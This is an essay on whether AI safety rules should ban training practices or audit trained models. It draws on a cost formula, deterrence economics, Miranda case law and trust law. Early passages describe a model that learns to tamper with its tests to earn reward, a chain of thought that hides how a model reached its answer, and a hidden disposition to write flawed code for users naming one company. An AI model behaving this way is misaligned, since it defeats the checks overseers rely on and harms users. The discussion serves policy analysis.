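# When AI safety rules should ban whole practices instead of auditing results

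## Why some rules forbid more than the harm they aim at

In the United States, a bar that sells a beer to a twenty-year-old breaks the law, even if the customer walks home and harms nobody. Legislators set the age limit largely to prevent drunken crashes, and only some sales to young drinkers lead to one. But a bartender cannot tell beforehand which sales will, and a police officer who learns of a sale from a crash is too late to prevent it. Anyone can check a customer's age on an ID card. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the economics of law enforcement, mention the offence as an unusual case of strict criminal liability, in which the prosecutor need not show that the seller was at fault.

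Lawyers call a rule of this kind prophylactic, after the medical word for preventive treatment. A prophylactic rule forbids a whole category of conduct to prevent a harm that only some instances cause. Its over-breadth is the harmless or useful conduct it also forbids, which here means drinking any beer that would have caused no harm. In legal argument "over-broad" is usually a criticism, but the over-breadth of a prophylactic rule is more like a drawback that the drafters knew about and accepted. The sensible complaint is that they accepted too much of it.

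AI regulators and the companies that build AI models face the same kind of choice. They can ban a way of training, building or releasing models, even when it would do no harm. Or they can allow it and rely on an outcome audit, which means examining a model after training or release to see what it does or contains, and basing permission or a penalty on the result. A roadside breath test is similar, because it leaves people free to drink and measures the alcohol in them when they drive.

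Policy writers usually make a slightly different distinction, between measures that prevent harm and measures that respond to it. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count licences and pre-release tests as preventive, and incident reports and takedown duties as responsive. Timing alone does not separate audits from bans, because a pre-release test can be an outcome audit and still come before any harm. The difference is that an inspector enforcing a ban checks how the developer made the model, while an outcome auditor examines the model itself. The choice between them therefore depends a good deal on how much anyone can learn by examining a model.

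### What an auditor has to look for

An engineer can find out how a payroll program treats overtime by reading its code. A large AI model's code mostly instructs a computer to multiply and add long lists of numbers. The model's behaviour depends on those numbers, called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training software, not an engineer, set their values through a huge number of small adjustments, each of which nudged the model's output towards a better score on some measure. Researchers can extract some meaning from the weights, but nobody can yet read them and list what the model will tend to do.

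*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), an article that mostly argues against new technology laws, describes the legal version of this difficulty. A self-driving truck accelerates into a traffic jam because its navigation system mistook the stopped cars for background scenery. The error is somewhere in the system's weights, and no lawyer can trace it to a programmer's decision.

Much of the worry concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many behaviours and the training software adjusts it to repeat those that earn reward. Suppose the task is to write a program, and the model is rewarded when the program passes a set of tests. The model can write a correct program, write one that passes these tests but fails on everything else, or tamper with the tests. All three earn the same reward, so the habit the model picks up depends on what it happened to try and how often that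 worked. The engineers find out which habit it learned only afterwards, if at all.

Many current models also produce a chain of thought, the text in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts. Auditors value it because a model that plans to tamper with a test will sometimes write that down. But training shapes the chain of thought just as it shapes other output, and the written reasoning can leave out how the model reached its answer.

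What an auditor most needs to find, then, is a hidden disposition: a tendency in a trained model that ordinary testing does not show and that may appear only in certain conditions. Imagine a coding model that writes sound code for everyone except users who mention one particular company. A tester who never types the company's name will pass the model, and will do so in good faith. The developer may know no more than the tester. (Courts have met something similar without any machines: the Miranda warnings grew out of police questioning in which judges could not see the coercion they had to rule on.)

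### What a ban costs and what an audit costs

A short calculation can compare a ban with an audit, though its inputs are hard to obtain. Each use of a practice, such as a disputed training method, is an instance. Let q be the share of instances that are harmful, H the harm done by a harmful instance that nobody stops, and b the benefit of a harmless one. The audit catches a share d of harmful instances (its detection rate) and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones (its false alarm rate). Each audit costs a.

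A ban that everyone obeys prevents all of the harm and throws away all of the benefit. Its cost, averaged over every instance, is just its over-breadth:

(1 − q)b

Auditing has a cost in missed harm, a cost in harmless instances that it blocks by mistake, and its own expense:

q(1 − d)H + (1 − q)fb + a

Set one against the other and rearrange, and the ban is cheaper when

q(1 − d)H + a > (1 − q)(1 − f)b

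The left side is the harm that auditors miss plus what society pays them. The right side is the benefit that would be lost under a ban but kept under auditing. The formula is simplified in the ban's favour because it leaves out the cost of enforcing the ban. It also assumes that harmful instances bring negligible benefit.

Suppose 2% of instances are harmful (q = 0.02), with f = 0.05 and, in any common unit, H = 1,000, b = 10 and a = 1. The loss from an obeyed ban is then 9.8. The loss from auditing is 20(1 − d) + 1.49, where the 1.49 consists of 0.49 from false alarms and 1 from the audit itself. The ban is better if the audit catches fewer than about 58% of harmful instances. If H is 10,000, the ban is better unless the audit catches at least about 96%. An audit that catches 90% of harmful instances is therefore much better than a ban when H is 1,000 and much worse when H is 10,000.

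The answer is equally sensitive to q. With H back at 1,000, halving q to 1% means the ban beats only an audit with a catch rate below about 16%, while doubling q to 4% raises that threshold to about 80%. When q falls a little below 1%, the ban does worse than having no rule, because the loss from doing nothing, qH, is then smaller than the benefit the ban gives up.

The comparison so far assumes that everyone obeys the ban. Suppose instead that half the conduct continues in secret, unaudited. At H = 1,000, the secret half does its full harm of 10, and stopping the other half loses 4.9 in benefit, for a total loss of 14.9. With an audit that catches only 40% of harmful instances, the total loss is 13.5, so even this rather bad audit is better than the ban.

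| Policy | Cost if H = 1,000 | Cost if H = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 20 | 200 |
| Audit that catches 40% | 13.5 | 121.5 |
| Audit that catches 90% | 3.5 | 21.5 |
| Ban, fully obeyed | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Ban, half obeyed | 14.9 | 104.9 |

The right-hand column may come as a surprise. When H is 10,000 the half-obeyed ban overtakes the 40% audit. The reason is that the ban lets half of the harm through and the audit lets through 60% of it, and once H is large enough very little else matters. (With these inputs the two policies cost the same when H is about 1,700.)

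Let s be the share of the conduct that continues in secret under a ban. The expected loss under the ban is then sqH + (1 − s)(1 − q)b. As H grows, whether the ban beats auditing depends increasingly on whether s, the share of the harm that gets past the ban, is smaller than 1 − d, the share that gets past the audit. If s is larger, the ban does worse at every level of H, unless the audit is very expensive or constantly raises false alarms. People break a rule in secret when they expect to get away with it, so s will be high wherever breaches are hard to detect. A ban therefore helps only if breaking it is easier to detect than the harm, and even that may not be enough. The half-obeyed ban in the table meets this condition at both levels of H but still does worse than the audit when H is 1,000, because of the benefit it gives up.

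The drinking age passes this test, since the police can send a twenty-year-old into a bar and see whether the bar serves them. Compliance with AI rules is not always so easy to observe, and Curl and Rozenshtein tell lawmakers to ask early on whether anyone can observe it. In their examples, an official can easily verify that a developer submitted a model for review or that a shipment of chips crossed a border. It is much harder to establish whether a company's internal safety practice matches its public promises, and enforcement then depends on whistleblowers, audits and investigations. A ban on releasing a certain kind of model looks easy to verify, like the chip shipment. A ban on a training method looks harder, because a company would use the method inside its own data centre and need never mention it. Advocates of such a ban should explain how anyone would notice a breach.

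The half who carry on in secret may be disproportionately those who do harm, which would make the ban's results worse. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where newcomers can enter a market cheaply, rules that bind only the established firms may push the activity towards less scrupulous ones. In the extreme case, the ban stops every harmless instance and none of the harmful ones. With H at 1,000, the total loss is then 29.8 under the ban, compared with 20 under no rule.

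For AI, most of these inputs are guesses. Nobody has the counts needed to estimate q, the share of training runs of a given type that leave a model with a dangerous disposition. H ranges from a minor inconvenience to a catastrophe, depending on the disposition and how many people use the model. Companies have some idea of what a method is worth to them, but b is its worth to everybody. s can't be known until the ban exists. The audit's price is easy to estimate. Researchers can at least measure d and f by planting a disposition in a model and seeing whether auditors find it, though a planted disposition may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident.

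Averages also hide the difference between harms that can be remedied and harms that can't. Curl and Rozenshtein think prevention is worth more when harm is irreversible or happens too fast for a remedy, but the formula can reflect this only through a larger H, which is a crude way to treat irreparable loss. The formula is still useful with bad numbers, because two people who disagree about a ban can use it to find out whether they disagree about the size of the harm, how common it is, or what auditors can find. Each of these disagreements calls for quite different evidence.

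### Why larger penalties do not rescue a weak audit

An obvious alternative to a ban is to keep the audit and raise the penalty. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, and the economist Gary Becker built a formal theory around it in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Polinsky and Shavell give the standard formula, in which the best fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. If auditors catch one offender in ten, the fine is ten times the harm. The expected fine then equals the harm, so a person goes ahead only when the gain is greater than the harm. Becker also argued that higher fines could save money. Police and courts cost money, while a fine only transfers it, so a state might hire fewer police, set higher fines and deter just as much crime.

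The formula can call for a fine larger than the offender can pay. If a harm is $10 billion and the chance of detection is one in ten, the fine should be $100 billion. A start-up with $500 million cannot pay that, so the most it can expect to lose is $50 million, which is half a percent of the harm. Any project expected to earn its owners more than $50 million is therefore worth the risk to them. Polinsky and Shavell make the general point that deterrence falls short when the offender's wealth is less than the harm divided by the chance of detection. In their simplest model, the cheapest policy already sets the fine at everything the offender owns, so the fine cannot be raised when detection gets worse.

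Lawyers call a party who cannot pay the full judgment "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that the label fits companies as well as individuals. According to Shavell (2005), parties whose assets fall short of the harm they might do take too little care and also engage in the dangerous activity too often, because they will never pay for all of that harm. One remedy discussed there is a minimum asset requirement, which would bar anyone from the activity who could not pay for the harm it might cause. That seems workable for a harm of $50 million. For a harm of $10 billion, it would limit the activity to a few giant companies, and for a harm greater than any company's assets, it would amount to a ban.

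Prison is the other way to make penalties more severe. Polinsky and Shavell show that the threat of prison can deter people who couldn't pay a large enough fine, and that the threat places no burden on society if the law punishes only those who fall below some standard of care and everybody meets it. This supports keeping audits and holding executives to account. But a court would have to determine what adequate care would have been, and with hidden dispositions the experts may not know. Very severe punishment may also make judges and juries refuse to convict, as Becker noted, and lead people to work harder to avoid detection, as Polinsky and Shavell add. For an AI company, the easiest way to avoid detection might be to stop looking for hidden dispositions in its own models.

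People with experience of courts tend to say that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. Curl and Rozenshtein repeat this finding and conclude that spending money on detection may do more than raising statutory penalties. Becker reasoned that if a ten percent rise in the chance of conviction deters offenders more than a ten percent rise in the punishment, they must on balance like risk. People have long argued about whether this is true of burglars, but it does not seem far-fetched for a young company that has staked everything on a technical lead.

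A ban also needs penalties, and the companies that break it can pay no more than those that fail an audit, but the penalties can be smaller. An audit regime leaves the decision with the developer, who will decide well only if the expected fine matches the harm. Under a ban, the expected fine only has to exceed what the developer would gain by breaking the rule. If a forbidden training method is worth $100 million to a company and inspectors would catch its use four times in five, any fine above $125 million is enough, and many companies could pay that. If the chance of detection falls to one in a hundred, the fine must exceed $10 billion, and the ban has the same problem as the audit regime, because many companies could not pay.

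This is part of an older argument about when the state should rely on lawsuits and when it should regulate directly. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. For AI, the first and last favour liability, because developers generally know more about their models than officials do, and lawsuits are less expensive to run when courts act only after an injury. The other two favour regulation, because developers may be unable to pay the damages and victims of a model's hidden disposition may never learn whom to sue. In the working-paper version (1983), Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to be "directly constrained in important ways". That supports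 regulating them in advance but doesn't by itself support banning them, because a duty to install a safety device is also a direct constraint.

### Deciding beforehand or afterwards

Legal scholars have a parallel debate about the form a law should take, usually starting from Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*. A limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a prohibition on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Kaplow distinguishes them by when the law is given its content. Legislators decide what a rule requires before anyone drives, while a court decides what a standard requires after the fact. Rules therefore take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply and to obey, since every driver has to predict what a judge would think. If the conduct is very common, doing the work once, in advance, is more efficient, but if it is rare and varied, it makes more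 sense to wait for the cases that arise.

By that reasoning, the largest AI training projects seem suited to a standard, because only a few companies undertake them and each project is different. Companies make smaller adjustments to existing models constantly, so a rule would save more there. But Kaplow assumes that a court can establish afterwards what happened. "Excessive speed" works as a standard because skid marks and witnesses can show how fast a driver was going. If auditors miss a model's hidden disposition, the court has nothing to apply a standard to. The case for a prophylactic rule in AI therefore rests mainly on poor detection, and hardly at all on the savings Kaplow described.

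Kaplow also argued that rules need not catch more harmless conduct than standards do. People who assume otherwise are often comparing a simple rule with a subtle standard, but legislators can write a complicated rule with exceptions, and a court can apply a standard crudely. How much harmless conduct a ban covers thus depends partly on how it is drafted. There is a practical limit to adding exceptions, since each one gives inspectors another thing to verify and developers another description they can try to fit.

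Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that regulation of advanced AI start with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and move towards specific rules over time. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, they write, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They list their assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can prescribe them. If those assumptions are wrong, they accept that relying more on rules might be better. They also want regulators and outside parties to monitor closely how developers comply. A broad duty to be safe is only about as effective as the examination used to enforce it, and examiners may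 miss a system's hidden dispositions. A regulator who starts with principles therefore relies on reasonably good detection, at least for urgent harms.

### The case for leaving it to the common law

Dickinson would go further and have legislators mostly stay out. On this view, the general law of negligence, defective products, fraud and defamation already covers most of the harm a new machine can cause, and judges extend it case by case as facts emerge. A legislature that writes laws early has to guess, under the influence of frightened voters and well-organised companies, and the resulting laws will be hard to repeal.

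Dickinson's article uses elevator laws as an example. When passenger elevators spread in the nineteenth century, courts mostly held builders and owners to the ordinary duty of reasonable care, but legislatures went further. Many states made it illegal for anyone under eighteen to operate an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. New York barred women from operating one before seven in the morning. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Nearly everything that each of these prophylactic rules forbade was harmless.

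Dickinson describes how the English Crown at first punished seditious printers after they had published. By the time officials had identified a pamphlet and found its printer, many copies were already in circulation, so the Crown made it a crime to print without a license. Prophylactic rules rest on the same reasoning, that authorities should control a practice when punishment after the fact comes too late. The reasoning is sound enough, but the Crown counted criticism of itself as harm. Whoever writes a prophylactic rule also decides what counts as harm, and comparing the drawbacks of different rules does not protect against a bad definition.

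Early rules can also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Big firms care a lot about the details of regulation and can pay people to shape them, while each member of the public has little at stake. Dickinson points to a Mississippi law that requires social networks to verify users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply, which left the market to the large platforms. Rules can also ossify, a term Dickinson takes from earlier writers on administrative law. Agencies find amending a rule so slow and risky that they leave it in place after the technology has changed, and in AI a definition can become outdated within a few years.

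The strongest part of the argument is about knowledge. Dickinson borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that the information needed for a good rule is scattered among the people doing the work, and that lawmakers cannot collect it. In the cost comparison, this means the regulator does not know b. A ban makes this worse by stopping the trials that would have revealed b and the experience from which anyone might have learned q. A mistaken audit at least leaves a record to learn from. Curl and Rozenshtein, who decline to take sides, grant much of this. They say that responding to harm after it happens lets society adjust its policy to what it has seen, though they call that "cold comfort" for the people harmed in the meantime.

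Dickinson also addresses the fact that nobody can read a model's weights. Courts could apply strict liability, which makes a company pay for an injury without proof of fault. They could also use *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which presumes carelessness when an accident is of a type that ordinarily happens only through negligence. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated without warning, a federal court let the case proceed although the plaintiff's expert could not identify the software bug responsible. Dickinson cites a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis to treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of everyone, human or machine, who does the same task. Dickinson concedes that new technology sometimes calls for new law, but says that courts usually need only work out how existing law applies.

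These are good answers to who should pay when a machine has injured somebody and nobody can explain why. They help less with hidden dispositions, because each begins with an injury that somebody noticed. The Toyota drivers knew that their cars had accelerated, but a business whose software a model has quietly weakened may blame the eventual break-in on bad luck and never sue. Strict liability also removes the need to prove fault without increasing the defendant's assets, so Shavell's judgment-proof company still can't pay the full damages. Dickinson's case is most persuasive for defamation and car crashes, where victims know they have been harmed and a company can afford the damages, and weakest where H is enormous and d is low.

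Rules written in advance do not always discourage new activity. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that fear of lawsuits can stop a firm from pursuing an innovation that is worth more to society than to the firm, and that safety standards set beforehand can make the firm willing to pursue it again if compliance reduces or removes its liability. This argument supports bans less than it supports standards that a firm can meet while carrying on with its business, though developers can at least see from a clearly defined ban what they are still allowed to do.

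Dickinson's point about lost experiments holds up better than the rest of the argument. A ban on a training method stops both the company that wants to sell the result and the safety researcher who wants to find out whether the method is dangerous. Drafters can add an exception for research, and probably should. But then an inspector who finds the method in use has to work out what the developer meant to do with it, which makes breaches harder to detect.

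## Miranda warnings and coercion that courts could not see

For about thirty years before 1966, American courts used something close to an outcome audit for confessions. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to compel people to testify against themselves in criminal cases. Judges read it, along with the guarantee of due process, as barring forced confessions from trials. Police could question an arrested suspect largely as they chose. If the defendant later objected, a judge reviewed everything that had happened during the interrogation and decided whether the police had overborne the suspect's will. If they had, the jury was not supposed to hear the confession.

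### Judging confessions one at a time

Almost any circumstance could bear on whether a confession was coerced. Caminker (2001), in *Miranda and Some Puzzles of 'Prophylactic' Rules*, lists the suspect's knowledge of their rights, their maturity and mental health, whether they were hungry, drunk or exhausted, how long the questioning lasted, and what tactics the officers used. Judges had trouble establishing these facts because usually only the officers and the suspect had been in the room, and their accounts conflicted. Judges tended to believe the officers, and Caminker suspects that officers who noticed this grew more confident about shading their testimony.

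Even with better testimony, courts could not have reliably identified involuntary confessions, because nobody can measure whether a suspect's will was overborne. Caminker imagines two suspects. One is mentally disturbed, exhausted and ravenous, and is questioned for three hours under bright lights. The other is stable and only slightly hungry, but officers shackle this suspect to a chair for ten hours and promise food only after a confession. A judge who knew all of this for certain would still have to guess which of them, if either, confessed involuntarily.

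The test also failed to govern the police. Klein (2001) points out in *Identifying and (Re)Formulating Prophylactic Rules, Safe Harbors, and Incidental Rights* that the Supreme Court could not review enough cases to correct the lower courts' mistakes. Each ruling depended on its own facts, so officers never learned which techniques they had to give up, and some kept violating the Constitution.

### What Miranda requires

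In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court gave judges a simpler question to answer before they consider whether a confession was voluntary, which is whether officers gave the required warnings. Before questioning a suspect in custody, officers must explain that the suspect may remain silent, that prosecutors can use any answers in court, that the suspect may have a lawyer present, and that the state will provide one if the suspect cannot afford it. Suspects may waive these rights, but questioning must end if they ask to stop or ask for a lawyer. If officers skip the warnings, prosecutors cannot use the answers to prove their case.

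The rule covers some harmless conduct. A suspect who is eager to confess, and answers an officer's first question before hearing the warnings, has made a voluntary statement, but prosecutors cannot use it at trial as proof of guilt. Chief Justice Earl Warren, who wrote for the majority, conceded that the statements in the four cases before the Court might not have been involuntary "in traditional terms". He based the rule instead on the conditions in which police questioned suspects. Questioning took place in secret, official inquiries since the 1930s had documented beatings, and officers in Brooklyn had recently burned a potential witness with cigarettes. The Court therefore presumed that all unwarned questioning in custody was coercive.

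Proving that officers gave no warnings is much easier than proving that they broke someone's will. The facts behind a later U.S. Supreme Court decision, *Vega v. Tekoh* (2022), are an example. In 2014 Carlos Vega, a Los Angeles sheriff's deputy, questioned a nursing assistant, Terence Tekoh, about a patient's accusation of sexual assault. Tekoh wrote an apology, which prosecutors used at trial. The two men disagreed about whether Vega had coerced it, but nobody disputed that Vega had given no warnings. The *Miranda* rule still did not keep the apology out, because it applies only in custody, and the first trial judge decided that Tekoh was not in custody when Vega questioned him at the hospital where he worked. A second judge also admitted the apology, but the jury acquitted Tekoh.

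Justice Byron White, dissenting in Miranda, asked why, if custody is so intimidating that no unwarned answer can be free, anyone should believe the same suspect who says they don't want a lawyer. The majority's answer was to place a heavy burden on the government to prove that a waiver was genuine. Courts still had to decide whether the suspect had acted freely, but in waiving their rights rather than in confessing.

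Police have since become good at obtaining waivers, as Schulhofer (1997) agrees in his defence of the decision, *Bashing Miranda Is Unjustified—and Harmful*. By 1972, according to Caminker, the old voluntariness test did little to screen out coerced confessions. Klein distinguishes prophylactic rules from "safe harbors", which protect officials who follow a set procedure even if they have violated the right. Klein counts Miranda as prophylactic, which is right for officers who skip the warnings, but it has become close to a safe harbour for officers who read them.

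### Whether judges may make such a rule

The law professor Joseph Grano argued in 1985 that courts have no authority to make prophylactic rules. Klein describes the dilemma such critics raise. If the Constitution forbids the use of statements taken without warnings, the Court should not allow exceptions. If it does not, the Court has no authority to reverse a state's conviction because officers skipped a precaution that judges invented.

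David Strauss disagreed in 1988, arguing that such rules are a normal and necessary part of constitutional law. For example, courts are suspicious of laws that restrict speech based on its content because they would often err if they tried to judge directly whether legislators meant to suppress an opinion. Strauss considers the errors of case-by-case judging a good reason to adopt a broader rule. Klein adds that a court that can't perfectly distinguish compelled confessions from voluntary ones must either admit some compelled confessions or exclude some voluntary ones, and that no principle requires it to prefer admitting compelled ones.

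Mitchell Berman distinguishes deciding what the Constitution means from adopting rules for deciding, under uncertainty, whether someone has violated it. Courts do both. On this reading, the Fifth Amendment forbids compelled statements, and Miranda is a rule for when judges should treat a statement as compelled, since they often can't find out whether it was. Caminker reaches much the same conclusion and would drop the word "prophylactic", because ordinary constitutional doctrine works the same way. This seems a fair description of what judges do, but it doesn't settle how many voluntary confessions they should give up to exclude one more compelled one.

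The justices answered that question one exception at a time. They let prosecutors use an unwarned statement to contradict a defendant who testifies, use physical evidence that the statement led to, and use answers to urgent questions about public safety. Each time, they said that the rule's benefits in that setting did not justify its drawbacks. In *Against Orthodoxy*, a critique of the prophylactic label, Rosenthal (2007) calls this "freewheeling cost-benefit analysis" that might lead to any result. The exceptions also gave officers a reason to skip the warnings, and Caminker cites mounting evidence that some deliberately do so to get statements that can be used if the suspect testifies.

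Congress had tried to restore the old test for federal cases in 1968, but the statute did not reach the Supreme Court until *Dickerson v. United States* (2000), when the justices struck it down by seven votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who had once written that violating Miranda did not violate the Constitution, now called Miranda a constitutional rule that Congress could not override. He barely tried to reconcile the two positions. Cassell (2001), a law professor who had pursued the litigation against the warnings, remembers wondering where the rest of the opinion was.

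In Vega, Tekoh sued the deputy for damages and lost, six votes to three. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the Miranda rules are prophylactic and that breaking them does not by itself violate the Fifth Amendment. They still bind Congress and the states, because the Court judged them necessary to protect the right. Alito thought that damages would add little deterrence and that excluding the statement from trial is normally remedy enough, though no judge had excluded Tekoh's statement. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that a rule must be a right secured by the Constitution if Congress cannot repeal it and defendants can enforce it. Under the majority's ruling, the Miranda rules still apply, but breaking them carries a weaker sanction than violating a full constitutional right.

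### How many convictions the warnings cost

One of the Court's reasons in Dickerson was that the warnings had done no significant harm to law enforcement. Cassell (1996), in *Miranda's Social Costs*, had argued that most people measured this harm incorrectly, by counting only the convictions lost when judges excluded confessions under Miranda. Such losses are very rare. A study of 3,626 cases in Chicago found about one, or 0.028%. But this count omits cases in which a suspect hears the warnings and says nothing, because there is no confession to exclude.

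Cassell estimated these lost confessions from studies that compared confession rates before and after the decision. *Still Handcuffing the Cops?* (Cassell and Fowles, 2017) reprints the results, and six of them illustrate the spread.

| Place | Confession rate before | Confession rate after | Change in points | In Cassell's average? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York County | 49.0% | 14.5% | −34.5 | Yes |
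| Philadelphia | 45% (estimate) | 20.4% | −24.6 | Yes |
| Pittsburgh | 48.5% | 29.9% | −18.6 | Yes |
| Kings County (Brooklyn) | 45% (estimate) | 29.5% | −15.5 | Yes |
| "Seaside City" (a pseudonym) | 68.9% | 66.9% | −2.0 | Yes |
| Los Angeles | 40.4% | 50.2% | +9.8 | No |

In the eight places whose data Cassell thought usable, the confession rate fell by an average of 16.1 percentage points. He also estimated that prosecutors need a confession to convict in 23.8% of cases. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 3.8% of all cases, or about 28,000 violent and 79,000 property cases a year at 1993 crime levels. This assumes that prosecutors were as likely to need a confession from the suspects who fell silent as from other suspects.

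Schulhofer mainly objects to Cassell's choice of studies. Cassell left out Los Angeles, where confessions rose, because prosecutors there might have collected the data differently before and after the ruling. He kept Philadelphia and Brooklyn, although their "before" figures were guesses by district attorneys who were publicly attacking the decision. Schulhofer also distrusts the New York County figure, the largest drop. It is based on confessions that prosecutors presented to grand juries, and they may have held back older ones that the new ruling had made useless. Cassell replies that a 1967 survey of Manhattan interrogations found a similarly low rate of 16.8%, but that survey had no earlier figure for comparison.

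These choices change the estimates substantially. Including Los Angeles and excluding the two guesses gives an average drop of 11.3 points and a loss of 2.7% of cases. Excluding New York County as well lowers these to 7.4 points and 1.8%. Schulhofer recalculated the drop as between 6.7 and 9.1 points and, after further deductions, estimated a loss of "at most only 0.78%" of cases. On Cassell's base that would still be about 22,000 cases a year, but Schulhofer believes the present loss is about zero because the data come from the 1960s and police have long since adapted.

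Neither estimate isolates over-breadth. Confessions may have fallen partly because officers stopped coercing them, which is what the Court wanted. The Court adopted the rule because judges could not see the coercion, and for the same reason no one has a matching estimate of how much coercion the warnings prevented. Caminker admits that neither courts nor legislatures can count the coerced confessions that get past a given test. Lost convictions at least leave traces in police records, so the harm from such a rule will tend to look better established than its benefit.

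A very low estimate of how many confessions Miranda prevents is also slightly awkward for Miranda's defenders, who must then explain what the warnings protect. Schulhofer answers that police used to obtain confessions through fear and now obtain them by exploiting suspects' misplaced confidence that they can talk their way out of trouble. That is a real improvement, but critics who expected the rule to hamper the police and admirers who expected it to shield suspects may both have overestimated its effect.

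Later researchers used clearance rates, the share of known crimes that police solve, because nobody collects confession rates nationally. Clearance rates fell sharply after 1966 and then levelled off. Cassell and Fowles modelled national data from 1950 to 2012, controlling for other possible causes, and found that clearance rates for violent crime, property crime, robbery, larceny and vehicle theft fell significantly after the decision. They think these falls understate the harm, since police can record a crime as cleared once they arrest someone, even if the suspect then keeps quiet and goes free.

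Schulhofer argues instead that the fall happened because the money and officers available to investigate each reported crime dropped sharply in the same years. The economist John Donohue objected that the result depends on which variables go into the model. Floyd Feeney, another critic, suspected problems with record-keeping and suggested riots and rising heroin use as other causes. Cassell and Fowles answered Donohue by averaging over many possible models, and reported that most of their findings held up. But averaging cannot correct for a cause that none of the models includes. Miranda applied to the whole country at once, which left no unaffected state for comparison, and much else changed in the late 1960s.

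Most scholars side with Schulhofer. The textbook chapter *The Practical Consequences of the Miranda Rule* reports that George Thomas and Richard Leo reviewed two generations of this research and concluded that Miranda's effect on confessions was negligible. Even after fifty years of argument, the evidence seems compatible with anything from almost no loss to a loss of a few percent of cases.

### Recording the interrogation instead

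The Court could have kept the old test and required stronger proof. In *Lego v. Twomey* (1972), a defendant asked it to admit confessions only if prosecutors proved beyond a reasonable doubt that they were voluntary, but the justices refused. Caminker suggests this was sensible because, when the evidence about what happened is so poor, courts applying a stricter standard would exclude more coerced confessions mainly by rejecting many voluntary ones that nobody can prove were voluntary.

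Improving the evidence is a more promising idea. Cassell and Fowles would modify the warnings, take away suspects' power to block all questioning, and require police to record interrogations. Recording makes an audit more likely to detect coercion, which reduces the need for a ban. The Court did something similar for sentencing in *North Carolina v. Pearce* (1969). It suspected that some judges were punishing defendants for winning an appeal, so it required any judge who imposed a harsher sentence after a retrial to put the reasons on the record, along with facts about the defendant's conduct since the first sentence.

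Caminker tests the idea with an imaginary Videotape Act and invented numbers. Suppose that 20% of the confessions admitted under the old test were coerced, compared with 1% under Miranda and 3% with videotape. Suppose also that 20% of the confessions excluded under Miranda were voluntary, compared with 3% with videotape. Caminker thinks the Court could reasonably prefer videotape, because it would lose a much smaller share of good evidence while admitting only slightly more coercion. Warren's opinion left room for this by inviting Congress and the states to devise procedures "at least as effective" as the warnings. If anything, Caminker's numbers understate the tape's advantage. They include voluntary confessions that judges exclude, but not those that suspects never make because an officer has just told them they may stay silent, which make up most of Cassell's 3.8%.

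Recording also has gaps, because officers can apply pressure before they switch the camera on, and someone can alter the tape afterwards. More importantly, even a complete and honest film of Caminker's two suspects would show the judge what the officers did without helping the judge decide whose will they overbore. Filming doesn't directly relieve the pressure on a suspect either, though officers may behave better if they expect a judge to watch. Officers would also once again lack a clear line, and Caminker worries that the vaguer the line, the closer police will go to it and the more often they will cross it. A legislature could require both warnings and cameras, since each addresses some problems that the other does not.

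### Which objections apply to AI rules

Grano's objection has little force against the AI rules that legislatures and laboratories might adopt. It concerns judges who bind Congress and the states without clear authority to do so. A legislature can generally forbid harmless conduct along with harmful conduct if it thinks the trade worthwhile, as with the drinking age, and a laboratory needs nobody's permission to give up one of its own training methods. (A laboratory can also abandon its rule whenever it likes, which Congress could not do with Miranda.)

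White's other objection applies in full to bans on ways of training AI models. He argued that the Miranda rule would keep voluntary, reliable confessions from juries, and that in "some unknown number of cases" a killer or rapist would go free and do it again. The future victims had no say in the rule and might never learn that it played a part in what happened to them. A ban on a training method likewise rules out good uses along with bad ones, and the people who would have benefited from the good uses may be just as hard to identify.

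That matters less when people have a close substitute for what is banned. If Miranda did little to hinder the police, as most scholars think, the main reason is that it left them such a substitute. After reading out a few sentences, an officer can ask the same questions, and many suspects still answer them. Similarly, a ban on an AI training method would do little to hinder developers only if they had another method that did nearly the same job.

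## Bans in trust, securities and antitrust law

English judges made prophylactic rules for people who manage other people's property more than two centuries before Miranda. In a trust, one person (the trustee) holds and manages property for another (the beneficiary), who may be a child or not yet born. The trustee decides what to sell, when and at what price, and usually knows more about the property than anyone else. If the trustee is also the buyer, the beneficiary may never find out whether the price was fair.

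### Trustees who deal with their own trusts

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a lease on the profits of a market on behalf of a child. Before it expired, the trustee asked the landlord to renew it for the child. According to judy.legal's *Keech v. Sanford*, the landlord refused because there would be no goods to seize if the rent went unpaid, only a promise that a child could not validly make. The trustee then took the lease for himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, ordered him to hand over both the lease and the profits, without accusing him of fraud. He admitted that it seemed hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease".

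*Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule* (Wilde, 2025) quotes Lord Leggatt of the UK Supreme Court on the likely reason a trustee may not take a lease that the landlord refuses to renew for the beneficiary. A trustee who stood to gain from a refusal might arrange one, or might not try very hard to avoid it. A court could easily check whose name was on the lease but could not measure how hard the trustee had tried.

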